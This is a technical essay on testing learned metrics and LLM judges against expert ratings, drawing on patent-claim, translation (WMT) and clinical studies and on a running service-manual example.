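PatClaimEval leads on every criterion, by 0.02 to 0.08 on four of them and by a larger margin on overall quality. Overall quality is a weighted average of the other four, with the most weight on completeness. The larger margin may partly reflect how the scores are produced, because PatClaimEval has a model trained directly on comparisons of that average, while GPT-4's overall score is calculated from its four separate scores.

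PatClaimEval chose correctly among "first is better", "second is better" and "equal" in 56.5% of comparisons of overall quality. Always choosing the most common answer would be correct about 35% of the time. UniEval, a general text evaluator, was next best at 52.7%, or seven fewer correct answers out of 184. The 95% interval for PatClaimEval's accuracy runs from about 49% to 64%, so PatClaimEval is not yet reliable enough to choose between two drafts without an expert.

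The test also puts the similarity metrics at a disadvantage because it treats two of their scores as tied only if they differ by less than 0.0001, so these metrics almost never predict a tie. About 31% of the comparisons are ties, which limits the metrics to roughly 69% accuracy. BLEU on single words was right on 52.2% of all comparisons, or about three-quarters of those that had a winner.

The GPT-4 judge was also a weak baseline. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its prompt listed the evaluation steps but limited the output to "scores ONLY", so the model couldn't compare the texts in writing first. Its accuracy figures can't come from 184 comparisons, because no whole number of correct answers out of 184 gives the 54.8% reported for completeness. All five figures fit a total of 135, so Jiang and colleagues probably scored GPT-4 on fewer comparisons than the other methods.

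### Scores or comparisons

Comparisons aren't affected by how strict each expert is, so Jiang and colleagues used them to combine ratings from several studies. But training a metric only on comparisons doesn't set a standard for what is good enough. Adding 0.1 to both scores in the example leaves the loss at 0.13, so a PatClaimEval score of 0.6 has no fixed meaning. A team that wants a pass mark therefore needs some absolute ratings.

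Some experts rate more strictly than others, so their ratings need adjusting before training. If one expert gives three drafts 60, 70 and 80 and another gives the same drafts 80, 90 and 100, subtracting each expert's mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. Zouhar and colleagues found training on MQM scores very unstable without this step. The adjustment works only if the experts rate drafts of similar quality. Otherwise it also removes real differences in quality, because an expert who received the worst drafts will seem strict.

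### One output or several

Criteria can conflict, since a claim may include every feature and still be ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose a separate model for each criterion. A single model with an output for each criterion can learn from all the ratings at once, which may help when there are few ratings.

In *Modeling Quality of Experience in German Automatic Text Summarization and Machine Translation*, Pham, Macketanz and colleagues (2025) tested both designs for predicting how readers perceive German text. Between 10 and 20 native speakers rated each of 91 summaries and 106 translations from 0 to 6 on pairs of adjectives such as grammatical and ungrammatical. The researchers condensed the ratings into four qualities for each type of text. For summaries, these were logic, complexity, clarity and predictability.

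One model with four outputs did better than four separate models on summaries, with a root mean squared error of 0.86 points compared with 0.90. The separate models did better on translations, with an error of 0.98 compared with 1.01. These differences are too small to support a general rule.

Adding 17 simple measurements, such as sentence length and readability scores, reduced the error to 0.83 for summaries and 0.93 for translations. With so few texts, a model may not learn from examples alone that long sentences are tiring, so it is useful to supply their length directly.

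The model's predictions differ from readers' ratings by an average of 11–13% of the scale, which Pham and colleagues describe as accurate. Always guessing the average rating would also come fairly close, because readers' ratings cluster around the middle. The published figures imply that this guess would have a typical error of about 1.0 for summaries and 1.25 for translations. The model explains about a third of the variation in summary ratings and 45% in translation ratings.

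The raters were also told to judge the language and ignore the content as far as they could. A model trained on their answers should therefore give Text B the same score as the approved reference.

### How many labels

The amount of training data varies widely. Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages*, put the largest public set of translation ratings at about 1.29 million. They condensed more than a million new ratings into 221,941 rated translations for 13 Indian languages. PatClaimEval used 1,044 comparisons for training and tuning.

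Few technical departments could collect a million ratings, but they can adapt an existing metric. Zouhar and colleagues took COMET, already trained on general translations, and trained it further on MQM scores for biomedical texts. Its correlation on biomedical translations rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 new judgements and to 0.328 with 6,000, so the first 1,000 improved it more than the next 5,000. Professional translators took 6.3 minutes per segment in Popov and colleagues' study. At that rate, 1,000 segments would take an expert about 105 hours.

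With a fixed budget, training on many texts with one rating each usually works better than training on a few texts with many ratings each, because the model averages out some of the random error across texts. For the test set, several ratings per text are worth the cost, since any error in those ratings directly distorts the result.

Adding artificial errors to text costs less than paying experts to rate it. Yoo and colleagues took 20,000 claims from granted patents and used language models to add defects, creating 20,000 invalid claims. Two patent specialists checked 500 of the results and agreed on 99.2% of the labels. PatentBERT, a small patent language model, learned to tell valid from invalid claims with 91.7% accuracy.

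Some of that success may come from traces that the artificial errors left in the text. A much simpler classifier that only weighs how often words occur reached 73.4%, although it can't tell whether "the sensor" refers back to an earlier "a sensor". The researchers also prompted for 5 to 15 defects in each set of claims, which makes detection easier than in a careful draft with one mistake. On 204 claims that US patent examiners had rejected as indefinite, PatentBERT caught only 56.4%. More than half of the cases the researchers' full system missed involved references running through several claims. The test set therefore has to contain real errors, although artificial ones are useful for training.

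### Keeping training and test data apart

A predictor can score well in a test by recognising documents from its training data. Suppose five models draft claims for the same patent, which gives ten pairs to compare. If a team puts a random 15% of all pairs in the test set, there is an 80% chance that this patent will have pairs in both the training and test sets. The predictor may then have learned in training that draft 1 beats draft 3 and draft 3 beats draft 2, so it can infer that draft 1 beats draft 2 when that pair appears in the test.

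Jiang and colleagues selected their test comparisons at random and don't mention keeping each patent's comparisons together in either the training set or the test set. If some patents appear in both sets, PatClaimEval's results may be higher than they would be on patents it has never seen. GPT-4 wasn't trained on these comparisons, so the overlap wouldn't have helped it.

Each source document should be assigned to training, tuning or testing together with all its drafts, references and ratings. Manuals for closely related pumps should also stay together, because they share most of their text. To find out whether the predictor will work on drafts from the next language model, the team should leave all drafts from one model out of training and tuning, and test on those. Drafts used to revise a prompt should also stay out of the test set, because an engineer who rewrites a prompt until it does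 well on 50 rated drafts has in effect trained on them.

### Documents longer than the model's input

The Patent-CE texts average 644 tokens and the longest has 1,461, so they fit easily into Longformer, whereas a service manual would not. Newer base models accept far more text, up to 128,000 tokens for Gemma 3. But a model that can read a long document may not score it reliably. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) acknowledges that it applies metrics to whole paragraphs, although researchers have mostly established the metrics' reliability on sentences.

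The usual alternative is to divide the document into passages and score each one. The divisions should follow the source, because otherwise a section missing from the draft would never receive a score. Each passage also needs its own expert rating for training. If a 40-section manual is rated poorly because one section is dangerous, applying that rating to every section would teach the model that the 39 sound sections are bad.

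Averaging the passage scores can hide a single bad passage. Using the lowest score exposes that passage but penalises long documents, because the predictor is more likely to wrongly give a low score to at least one of their passages. Having an expert read the lowest-scoring passages avoids both problems.

An LLM judge that accepts long inputs can read a whole document, including parts that only make sense together. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) used three such judges to rate 500 translated documents that were too long for standard metrics. The judges rated translation quality very highly, but without expert ratings of the same documents, nobody can tell whether the translations were good or the judges were lenient.

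### When the texts change

A learned metric can lose accuracy when it is applied to a new field, a problem known as domain shift. Most translation metrics are trained on WMT data, which includes a lot of news. Zouhar and colleagues collected about 25,000 expert judgements of translated biomedical abstracts to test metrics in another field. On WMT data, metrics trained on ratings clearly outperformed word-matching metrics such as BLEU. On the biomedical texts, their advantage was much smaller and sometimes disappeared. BERTScore, which uses a language model but isn't trained on ratings, didn't show the same loss.

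The cause seems to be the ratings, not the underlying language model. When the researchers trained the language model further on biomedical text, BERTScore improved but COMET did not. COMET was still the best metric on biomedical texts in absolute terms, so the findings don't justify going back to BLEU.

The comparison assumes that word-matching metrics work equally well in every field. The two sets of texts also differed in quality, with no marked errors in 72% of the biomedical segments but only 45% of the WMT ones. Two segments picked at random would both be free of marked errors 52% of the time in the biomedical set and 20% of the time in the WMT set, and such pairs can't be used to test whether a metric can tell a better segment from a worse one.

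Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) controlled for more of these differences in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*. They had the same six systems translate three kinds of text: news, documents about medicines, and log entries by shift workers in pharmaceutical and chemical plants. For each language pair, the same group of people judged the translations of all three. The logs, which are full of abbreviations and incomplete sentences, are the closest to a fitter's notes.

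On single segments, the metrics agreed with people about as well on the logs as on the news, and nearly as well as people agreed with one another. But people's judgements of single segments are noisy, which hid the metrics' weaknesses. When Schmidt and colleagues compared whole systems, agreement between people on the logs rose to 0.96 or more, while the metrics' agreement with people mostly stayed between 0.78 and 0.87. Averaging the scores of four metrics didn't help, which suggests that their errors are similar.

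The trained metrics also scored the logs 0.37 standard deviations lower than people did on average. xCOMET flagged 80% of the text that people had marked as wrong, but people had marked only 23% of the text it flagged. A fixed pass mark would therefore reject too many good texts. If a pass mark rejects the lowest 16% of normally distributed scores, lowering every score by 0.37 standard deviations raises the share of texts rejected to about 26%.

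Expert ratings of a few dozen new texts are enough to roughly correct such an offset. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of one, 50 ratings are enough to estimate the offset to within about 0.28. But correcting the offset doesn't fix a wrong ranking. For German translations of the medicines documents, people clearly preferred the commercial system DeepL to the open model X-ALMA, but the trained metrics scored X-ALMA higher. This reversal did not occur for Korean or Chinese.

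A GPT-4o judge showed no consistent bias towards high or low scores across the three fields, and Schmidt and colleagues recommend LLM judges for comparisons between fields. However, its scores for single segments followed people's judgements no better than a baseline that never saw the source. It beat the baseline only when the researchers averaged scores over at least six segments.

### When a small trained model beats a general judge

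A small model trained on the right texts can beat a much larger general one. PatentBERT reached 91.7% accuracy on patent claims at about a sixtieth of the cost of Llama-3-70B, which reached 70.1% without training on the task. On the real rejections, Llama caught only 8.3% of defects. That test contains no valid claims, so it can't measure false alarms, but a checker that misses more than 90% of defects is of little use. In translation, *Remedy-R* (2025) introduces a trained 7-billion-parameter evaluator that outperformed prompted 70-billion-parameter open models on WMT's 2022 data.

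A specialised judge's advantage depends on the criterion staying the same as in training. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes a test of specialised judges, most of them built to detect harmful content, on criteria they had not been trained for. Each did worse on average than a general model of similar size with a basic prompt.

A change in the intended reader can have the same effect. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) gave translation systems instructions about each text's audience and purpose. The LLM judge's scores rose, while scores from a trained metric and a relative of chrF fell. The judge and the trained metric disagreed on only about 10% of how-to texts, but on 21–50% of conversations and social media texts, where the metric tended to underrate good informal translations. If the pump maker rewrote its procedures for apprentices,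 it could change a judge's prompt in minutes, but it would need new ratings for a trained metric.

Many of the judges that lost to trained models, such as GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, are far behind current models, and newer results favour prompting more. With the ORBIT prompt, GPT-5.4 was twice as good as xCOMET-XXL at marking translation errors. In *CQA-Eval*, even the older GPT-4o agreed with clinical experts on correctness and relevance about as well as the experts agreed with one another. PatClaimEval's lead of 0.02 on completeness might well disappear against a current judge that compares the claims in writing before scoring them, as Pat-DEVAL requires.

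A department with a few dozen rated procedures is therefore better off starting with a prompted judge and using the ratings to test it. Training a model becomes worthwhile when the department has a thousand or more ratings of one type of document, applies the same criteria for years, and scores enough drafts for cost to matter. Even then, the judge remains useful for new products and new readers.

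The two can also be combined. Yoo and colleagues used PatentBERT's predictions for most claims and passed the least certain 20% to a version of Llama-3-70B that they had trained on the same data. The combination was right 95.1% of the time, slightly more often than the large model alone, at about a fifth of its cost. But the second model has to be good, because the combination did worse than PatentBERT alone when they used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model instead.

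## Testing whether a predictor can stand in for experts

A predictor can score every draft within seconds, but a department has to know which of its experts' decisions those scores can replace. A predictor may be reliable for one decision, such as choosing a language model for next year's manuals, and useless for another, such as approving a pump procedure. A single correlation with expert ratings doesn't show which decisions the predictor is reliable for.

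### What one correlation conceals

Suppose three models each draft four service procedures. An expert and a predictor score all twelve drafts from 0 to 100, with these invented results (expert first, predictor second):

| Procedure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 / 79 | 80 / 69 | 10 / 63 |
| 2 | 90 / 79 | 30 / 73 | 60 / 59 |
| 3 | 70 / 81 | 90 / 69 | 80 / 59 |
| 4 | 70 / 81 | 80 / 69 | 90 / 59 |
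| Average | 80 / 80 | 70 / 70 | 60 / 60 |

The predictor's average score for each model matches the expert's exactly, so the correlation across the three models is 1, and the department would choose model A on either set of scores. Within a single procedure, however, the predictor ranks drafts no better than chance. Comparing the three drafts of each procedure gives 12 pairs in total, and the predictor puts only six of them in the expert's order.

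The predictor does even worse at finding bad drafts. The expert gave very low scores to model C's draft of procedure 1 and model B's draft of procedure 2, yet both have the highest predicted score in their column. A pass mark of 60 would approve both and reject model C's other three drafts, two of which the expert rated 80 or higher. A predictor could behave like this if it had learned each model's style and usual quality.

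Pooling drafts from strong and weak systems can hide the same weakness in real studies. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, had ten systems translate film dialogue between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. An LLM judge then checked each translation against about 16 yes-or-no criteria. Established translation metrics correlated fairly well with the checklist results when all ten systems were pooled, but the correlation within each system's output was much weaker for the better systems.

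Of the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations that a metric scored in the top quarter, 10–12% met no more than 60% of the criteria. Of those in the bottom quarter, 62–70% met at least 90% of them. These figures overstate the metrics' errors somewhat, because the checklist also covers tone and politeness, which the metrics aren't designed to measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the main judge. Still, by the checklist's standard, a reviewer who read only the lowest-scoring quarter would spend most of the time on translations with little wrong.

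A check can also change many individual scores without affecting the ranking of systems. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* describes an evaluator with a separate check for inconsistent names and terms. That check changed 2,726 of 26,885 scores (10.1%), but no two systems swapped places. A team that looked only at the ranking could not tell whether the check had made the scores better or worse.

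### Which raters led in translation

The largest recent comparison of predictors is the score-prediction task at WMT 2025. Lavie and colleagues tested 48 predictors on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems per pair, and measured the two levels separately.

Soft pairwise accuracy was used to measure how well the rater agreed with people when comparing systems. For each pair of systems, a significance test gives one p-value from the human scores and another from the rater's scores. The accuracy for that pair is 1 minus the absolute difference between the p-values, so p-values of 0.02 and 0.40 give 0.62. Accuracy is therefore lower when the human scores clearly separate two systems but the rater's scores do not.

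For segments, they compared translations of the same source passage. The measure is the share of pairs on which the rater and the person agree about which translation is better, or that the two are equal. These are averages over the 14 language pairs with reference translations:

| Rater | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, a prompted reasoning model that reads the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
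| Claude 4, prompted | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2, based on GPT-4.1 mini | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1, embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25, trained | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22, trained | 0.709 | 0.539 |

LLM judges were best at ranking systems. Similarity metrics were best at ranking segments, ahead of the trained metrics that had done best in recent years. Their lead was small, with YiSi-1 only about two points ahead of COMET-22. No metric or LLM judge ranked segments well. The best was right on 56% of pairs, while random guessing that never predicted a tie would be right on about 40%, because people scored about 19% of the pairs as equal. Kanojia and colleagues found similar results on the 2025 data, where three learned metrics chose the translation people preferred in only 56–58% of pairs.

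The LLM judges' weak results on segments may partly reflect coarse scores. A judge that gives two translations 85 each can't rank them, even if their quality differs. GEMBA-v2, which combines ten scores for each segment, did better on segments than the plain GPT-4.1 judge despite using a smaller model. Its prompt also differs, so combining scores may not be the only reason. Coarse scores matter less at the system level, where averages over many segments separate the systems.

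Lavie and colleagues say that the similarity metrics' success needs further analysis, but they suggest several reasons for it. They deliberately chose difficult source texts. The segments were longer than in earlier years, so there were fewer of them, and the translations covered more languages and a wider range of quality. Trained metrics tend to do worse on kinds of text missing from their training data.

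Another cause is that some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on automatic metrics. When the organisers excluded the systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level result rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed. Tuning therefore explains much of the gap but not all of it, because chrF still led with 0.786. The organisers advise against judging a system with a metric that played any part in its training. The same caution applies to a department that uses a predictor to revise its drafting prompt and then reports the predictor's scores as proof of improvement.

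Similarity metrics also need good references. Their system-level results were about 0.15 lower in languages where human evaluators had ranked the reference translation poorly than where they had ranked it first. Several LLM judges that worked without references did better in the languages with poor references. But those languages were Russian, Chinese and German, which language models handle well, so reference quality is probably only part of the reason.

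Even a correct ranking may rest on a difference too small for people to notice. Lavie and colleagues calculated how far apart two systems' scores must be for there to be an 80% chance that human scores also differ significantly. The gap is 3.0 points for BLEU and 6.1 for GPT-4.1, but gaps of only 0.87 and 1.5 points are usually enough to pass the metric's own significance test. If a GPT-4.1 judge gives one model's manuals an average of 82 and another's 80, the difference may be statistically significant, but experts might not confirm it.

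The organisers presented the results of the next campaign in October 2026. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists their paper as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", a title that summarises the main finding. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) had similarly reported that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, used as judges, correlated better with human judgements at the system level than trained metrics did. This is useful for departments that can't send unpublished designs to an outside provider, but a result about ranking systems doesn't show that such a judge can approve a single document.

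### Finding the drafts that must not pass

A department that publishes drafts without reading them needs a predictor that separates good from bad, even if it ranks the good ones poorly. Lavie and colleagues tested this with catastrophic translations, which they defined as those that people scored below 10 out of 100. Many were in the wrong language, dialect or script. For each rater, the organisers chose the threshold that gave the best F1, in percent:

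| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Estonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 23 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 19 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 | 18 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 | 17 |

chrF scored 17% at finding the worst Serbian translations and GPT-4.1 scored 74%, although chrF was better at ranking segments overall. A team that chose between them by segment ranking would therefore have picked the one that is bad at finding the worst translations.

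The high scores for Arabic are less impressive than they look. Many raters scored exactly 76%, and a program that flagged every translation would get the same score if about 61% of them were catastrophic. In Estonian, even the second annotator scored only 24%, so people hardly agreed on which translations were catastrophic. All the scores are somewhat inflated because the organisers chose the thresholds after seeing the answers.

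The task of recognising error-free segments, which WMT added in 2026, is closer to what a technical department needs. It uses the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

If "positive" means flagged as faulty, TP are the faulty drafts that the predictor flags, FP are the sound drafts it flags, FN are the faulty drafts it approves, and TN are the sound drafts it approves. Suppose 10 of 200 drafts are faulty. A program that approves every draft is right 95% of the time. A predictor that flags eight of the faulty drafts and 12 sound ones is right only 93% of the time, but it is far more useful. Its MCC is 0.54, while the MCC of the program that approves everything is counted as 0.

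The result of such a test depends on the threshold used as the pass mark. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, compared two predictors with similar ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the share of positive cases a predictor finds against the share of negative cases it wrongly includes, at every possible threshold. One predictor had a slightly higher best Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), but its MCC fell quickly when the threshold moved. The other predictor's MCC stayed close to its best over a wider range of thresholds.

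Garland and Berger preferred the wider range for their own entry because they had to set the threshold on older data that was scored under different guidelines. A department is in the same position when it sets a pass mark on last year's drafts and applies it to a new model's drafts. It should plot the MCC for a range of pass marks and avoid a predictor that works at only one of them.

### Comparing the predictor with one more expert

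No single correlation or F1 threshold shows that a predictor is good enough for every task, because experts also disagree with one another. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) instead test whether the predictor represents the other experts at least as well as one of the experts does. The test needs at least three experts and between 50 and 100 texts.

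Suppose three experts rate a procedure 2, 4 and 5, and the predictor gives it a 4. The test leaves out each expert in turn and measures how far that expert and the predictor are from the remaining two. The distance is the root mean squared error:

- Without Expert 1, the remaining ratings are 4 and 5. The predictor's error is √((0² + 1²) / 2), or 0.71. Expert 1's error is 2.55, so the predictor is closer.
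- Without Expert 2, the remaining ratings are 2 and 5. Expert 2 and the predictor both gave a 4, so they are equally close.
- Without Expert 3, the remaining ratings are 2 and 4. The predictor's error is 1.41 and Expert 3's is 2.24, so the predictor is closer again.

The test repeats this for every procedure. For each expert, it then calculates d, the share of procedures on which the expert was closer minus the share on which the predictor was closer. Experts cost more than a program, so the test allows the predictor to be slightly worse, by a margin ε that the researcher chooses. A t-test checks whether d is reliably below ε:

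t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here, n is the number of procedures and s is the standard deviation of the individual results, which are 1 when the expert is closer, −1 when the predictor is closer and 0 for a tie. With 100 procedures and a margin of 0.2, the results might be:

| Expert left out | Predictor closer | Equal | Expert closer | d | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 40 | 35 | 25 | −0.15 | −4.40 | below 0.001 |
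| Expert 2 | 28 | 40 | 32 | 0.04 | −2.06 | 0.021 |
| Expert 3 | 20 | 35 | 45 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Running three tests raises the risk of a false success, so Calderon and colleagues apply a correction that requires the smallest p-value to be below about 0.009 and the middle one below about 0.018. The predictor therefore beats only Expert 1. It fails because it must beat at least half of the experts to pass.

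If the same proportions held over 150 procedures, the p-value for Expert 2 would fall to about 0.006 and the predictor would pass, so a failure may only mean that the sample was too small. The predictor can also pass without being as good as the best expert. Expert 3 was closer than the predictor more than twice as often as the reverse, and if Expert 3 is the one who notices missing isolation steps, replacing that expert with the predictor would leave the department worse off.

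To compare several predictors, Calderon and colleagues recommend calculating, for each expert, the share of texts on which the predictor was at least as close as that expert, and then averaging the shares. In this example, the shares are 0.75, 0.68 and 0.55, so the average is 0.66. The average distinguishes between predictors more finely than the number of experts beaten, which has only four possible values with three experts.

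The experiments covered six LLMs and four prompting techniques on ten datasets, labelled by crowd workers, trained annotators or experts. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed the test. This count is lenient because each dataset had up to 24 combinations and only one had to pass. Proprietary models such as GPT-4o did better than the open models of the time. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped more than asking the model to reason first or combining several answers.

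When faults are rare, a predictor can pass the test without detecting any. Suppose three experts read the same 100 drafts, four of which are faulty. All three reject those four, and each also wrongly rejects five sound drafts that the other two approve. Compared with any one expert, a predictor that approves every draft agrees less with the other two on the four faulty drafts, more on that expert's five mistakes, and equally on the remaining 91. Its d is −0.01 and its t is about −7, so it beats all three experts. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which any department with mostly sound drafts would need.

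*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor test that compares whole panels. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts, takes several human labels for each, and replaces one label per text with the predictor's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panels with alpha for the mixed ones. By default, the predictor passes if the test shows, at the 5% significance level, that replacing a label increases disagreement by less than 10%.

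The program that approves everything fails this version because alpha corrects for chance agreement. In the example, replacing one of the three experts with the program lowers alpha from 0.39 to about 0.18, far more than the permitted loss of 0.06.

The new test also works when different people label different texts, which is common when experts have little time. The older test could not handle 11 of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used. They tested 18 LLM judges, and 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed (35%). With the best of five prompting techniques for each combination, 95 passed (47%). The outcome depended mainly on the dataset, so passing on other datasets is weak evidence that a judge will work on pump manuals.

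Judges that passed with 300 texts often passed with about 100. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because annotators who agree less than that have little shared opinion for a judge to preserve. They also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a small group of annotators. If most of the raters are editors, a judge could pass without reflecting what fitters need, so the department should also test it against each group separately.

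### Clinicians, dietitians and psychologists

In medicine, how well an LLM judge agrees with experts depends on what they have to decide. *Evaluating clinical AI summaries with large language models as judges* (Croxford et al., 2025) compared LLM judges with clinicians who had rated summaries of patient records on an established nine-item scale. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the human ratings (95% interval 0.772 to 0.854). The median difference was zero, so the judge was not generally stricter or more lenient than the clinicians, but neither figure shows how often it missed a dangerous summary.

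Szymanski and colleagues (2025) found much weaker agreement in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*. Registered dietitians and clinical psychologists chose the better of two answers to questions from their own fields. The LLM judge's choice matched their overall preference 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. If both choices were equally common and there were no ties, chance agreement would be 50%, and these figures would correspond to kappas of about 0.36 and 0.28.

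The two results are not directly comparable because one is an intraclass correlation and the other is a rate of agreement. The tasks also differed. The clinical judge applied a detailed scale to a summary of given records, while the dietitians and psychologists gave an overall preference, which can draw on professional knowledge that is not in the judge's prompt. For example, an expert might reject a well-written answer because it would be bad advice for a particular patient.

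Similarly, the LLM judge that compared patent applications drafted from inventors' notes agreed with experts more on completeness than on legality. Pat-DEVAL's results suggest that spelling out the legal requirements can narrow this gap.

For the pump procedure, a judge is therefore more likely to match experts on whether the text gives the torque from the service sheet than on whether a new fitter could follow it. A department should test the judge on each criterion separately and use it only for those on which it matches experts well enough.

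### Testing for shortcuts

A predictor can agree with experts by relying on surface cues, as some claim checkers seem to do. Control tests reveal such shortcuts by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Expected result | Likely problem if it doesn't occur |
|---|---|---|
| Change 25 Nm to 35 Nm in the approved text | score falls below the pass mark | the predictor compares wording, not values |
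| Delete "Isolate the pump" | score falls below the pass mark | it assesses only what is present |
| Add true but unnecessary sentences | score stays the same or falls | it rewards length |
| Remove the service sheet from the input | agreement with experts falls clearly | it hardly uses the source |
| Replace the sheet with one that specifies 35 Nm | Text B overtakes the approved text | it relies on what is usual, not on the source |

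For the first two changes, the score must fall below the pass mark. If the pass mark is 80 and the approved text scores 92 but the altered one scores 90, the score reflects the error, but the altered text would still be published. The test also needs many texts to estimate the rejection rate precisely. If the predictor rejects 97 of 100 altered procedures, the 95% confidence interval for its true rejection rate runs from about 91% to 99%.

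Replacing the service sheet with a false but plausible one is a stricter test than removing it. When the sheet is missing, a predictor may lower all its scores because it has nothing to compare the drafts with. A false sheet reverses the correct ranking of the drafts, and only a predictor that uses the sheet will reverse its own ranking to match.

An LLM judge that answers yes-or-no questions should also be checked for a tendency to say yes. It should give opposite answers to "Does the text state the torque?" and "Does the text fail to state the torque?" Haznitrama and Oh tested candidate judges with reworded criteria, planted errors and changes of polarity like this one, and DeepSeek V4 Pro failed the polarity test.

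*Sentinel metrics*, which Perrella and colleagues introduced in 2024, apply the idea of missing information to a whole evaluation. They are trained like ordinary metrics but deliberately lack something that a proper evaluator needs. If a sentinel does well, the test rewards a shortcut. Lavie and colleagues included two of them in 2025:

| Rater | What it reads | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
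| Sentinel-src | source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |
| Sentinel-cand | translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | source and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| GPT-4.1 | source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |

Sentinel-src scores translations without having them as input, so every translation of a passage gets the same score. Its results show how well a rater can do without distinguishing between translations. The test was sound in this respect because it compared only translations of the same passage. If it had compared translations of different passages, Sentinel-src could have gained credit by identifying the difficult passages. A technical department runs the same risk if its test compares texts about simple brackets with texts about complicated control systems.

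Sentinel-cand's result is more troubling because the metric scores translations without the source and so can't measure their accuracy. It still did slightly better than CometKiwi at both levels and about as well as GPT-4.1 on segments. When the organisers removed the systems tuned to metrics, its system-level result rose to 0.684. Much of trained metrics' agreement could therefore come from how a translation reads. That alone can't explain GPT-4.1's large lead in ranking systems, but its segment score gives no evidence that it used the source.

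A technical team can build its own sentinel by running its judge on the drafts without the service sheets. If the judge's correlation with experts is 0.60 with the sheets and 0.57 without them, comparing the drafts with the sheets has added very little.

Corner cases show how predictors behave on texts that ordinary tests leave out. In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) tested metrics on translations from six early stages of a translation model's training, the worst of which were repetitive nonsense. Most metrics ranked the six stages sensibly, but CometKiwi, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT had some difficulty with the worst ones. UvA-MT scored the nonsense about as high as good systems' translations. This may be because its score is the average probability of the words, and repetition is easy for a language model to predict.

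Knowles and colleagues also paired 40 pieces of text, from punctuation marks to whole passages, with an empty source and an empty reference. All of this text was invented, since there was nothing to translate. One LLM-based rater gave every piece the lowest possible score. UvA-MT and another metric, Polycand-2, scored longer pieces higher, and some whole passages scored near the middle of the range for normal translations. A technical department could have the same problem when a file fails to load and the model writes a plausible procedure from nothing. A simple program that checks for an empty source prevents it.

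Testing an evaluator on human work is another useful control. In the two language pairs that included both kinds of human translation, *FACET* ranked those that started from machine output first and those written from scratch fifteenth. The translations that started from machine output may be more polished, but the evaluator may also favour text that resembles machine output or stays close to the source's structure. Distinguishing between these explanations requires human ratings of the same translations.

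### When agreement is enough

The replacement tests measure how closely a predictor agrees with experts. On this view, if its scores are as close to the experts' as another expert's would be, it doesn't matter how it reached them. Experts can't always explain their own ratings either, and a department choosing between two models needs to pick the right one more than it needs to know why the predictor scored them as it did.

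The 2025 results support this for ranking systems. GPT-4.1's agreement with people was high, and fell only from 0.849 to 0.840 when the organisers removed the systems tuned to metrics. If a judge did as well on a department's own manuals, with several models and enough documents, the department could reasonably use it to choose the model. When the department only needs an average, it can also use a sample of expert ratings to correct the judge's error.

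The predictor has to be tested for agreement with experts, not with another model. *North Small Translate: Advanced Cost-Effective Translation* (2026) describes training an error detector on a strong judge model's marks, because training on human marks alone was only slightly better than the baseline. That may be a good way to train a detector, but testing it against the same judge would only measure how closely it reproduces the judge's marks, including the mistaken ones.

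Agreement can also disappear once people act on the scores, as COMET-22's lower result with the tuned systems included shows. Similarly, a department that generates ten drafts and publishes the one with the highest score favours drafts whose faults the predictor misses. A test on ordinary drafts would not reveal this problem, so the experts also have to rate some of the selected ones.

The opposing view is that agreement alone never shows validity, because the predictor may be measuring something that accompanies quality rather than quality itself. The sentinel results, the program that approved everything and the invented table all support this view. In the table, the predictor agreed perfectly with the experts on the averages but approved the two worst drafts. This is the stronger position for decisions about single documents, where a predictor's reliance on a shortcut can lead to someone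 being injured.

However, no test can strictly meet this requirement, because nobody can list every shortcut in advance, and artificial errors may be easier to detect than real ones. Passing control tests is also not enough if the predictor doesn't agree with experts. A program that only compared numbers with the service sheet would pass the tests for the torque and the replaced sheet, but it couldn't tell a clear procedure from a confusing one.

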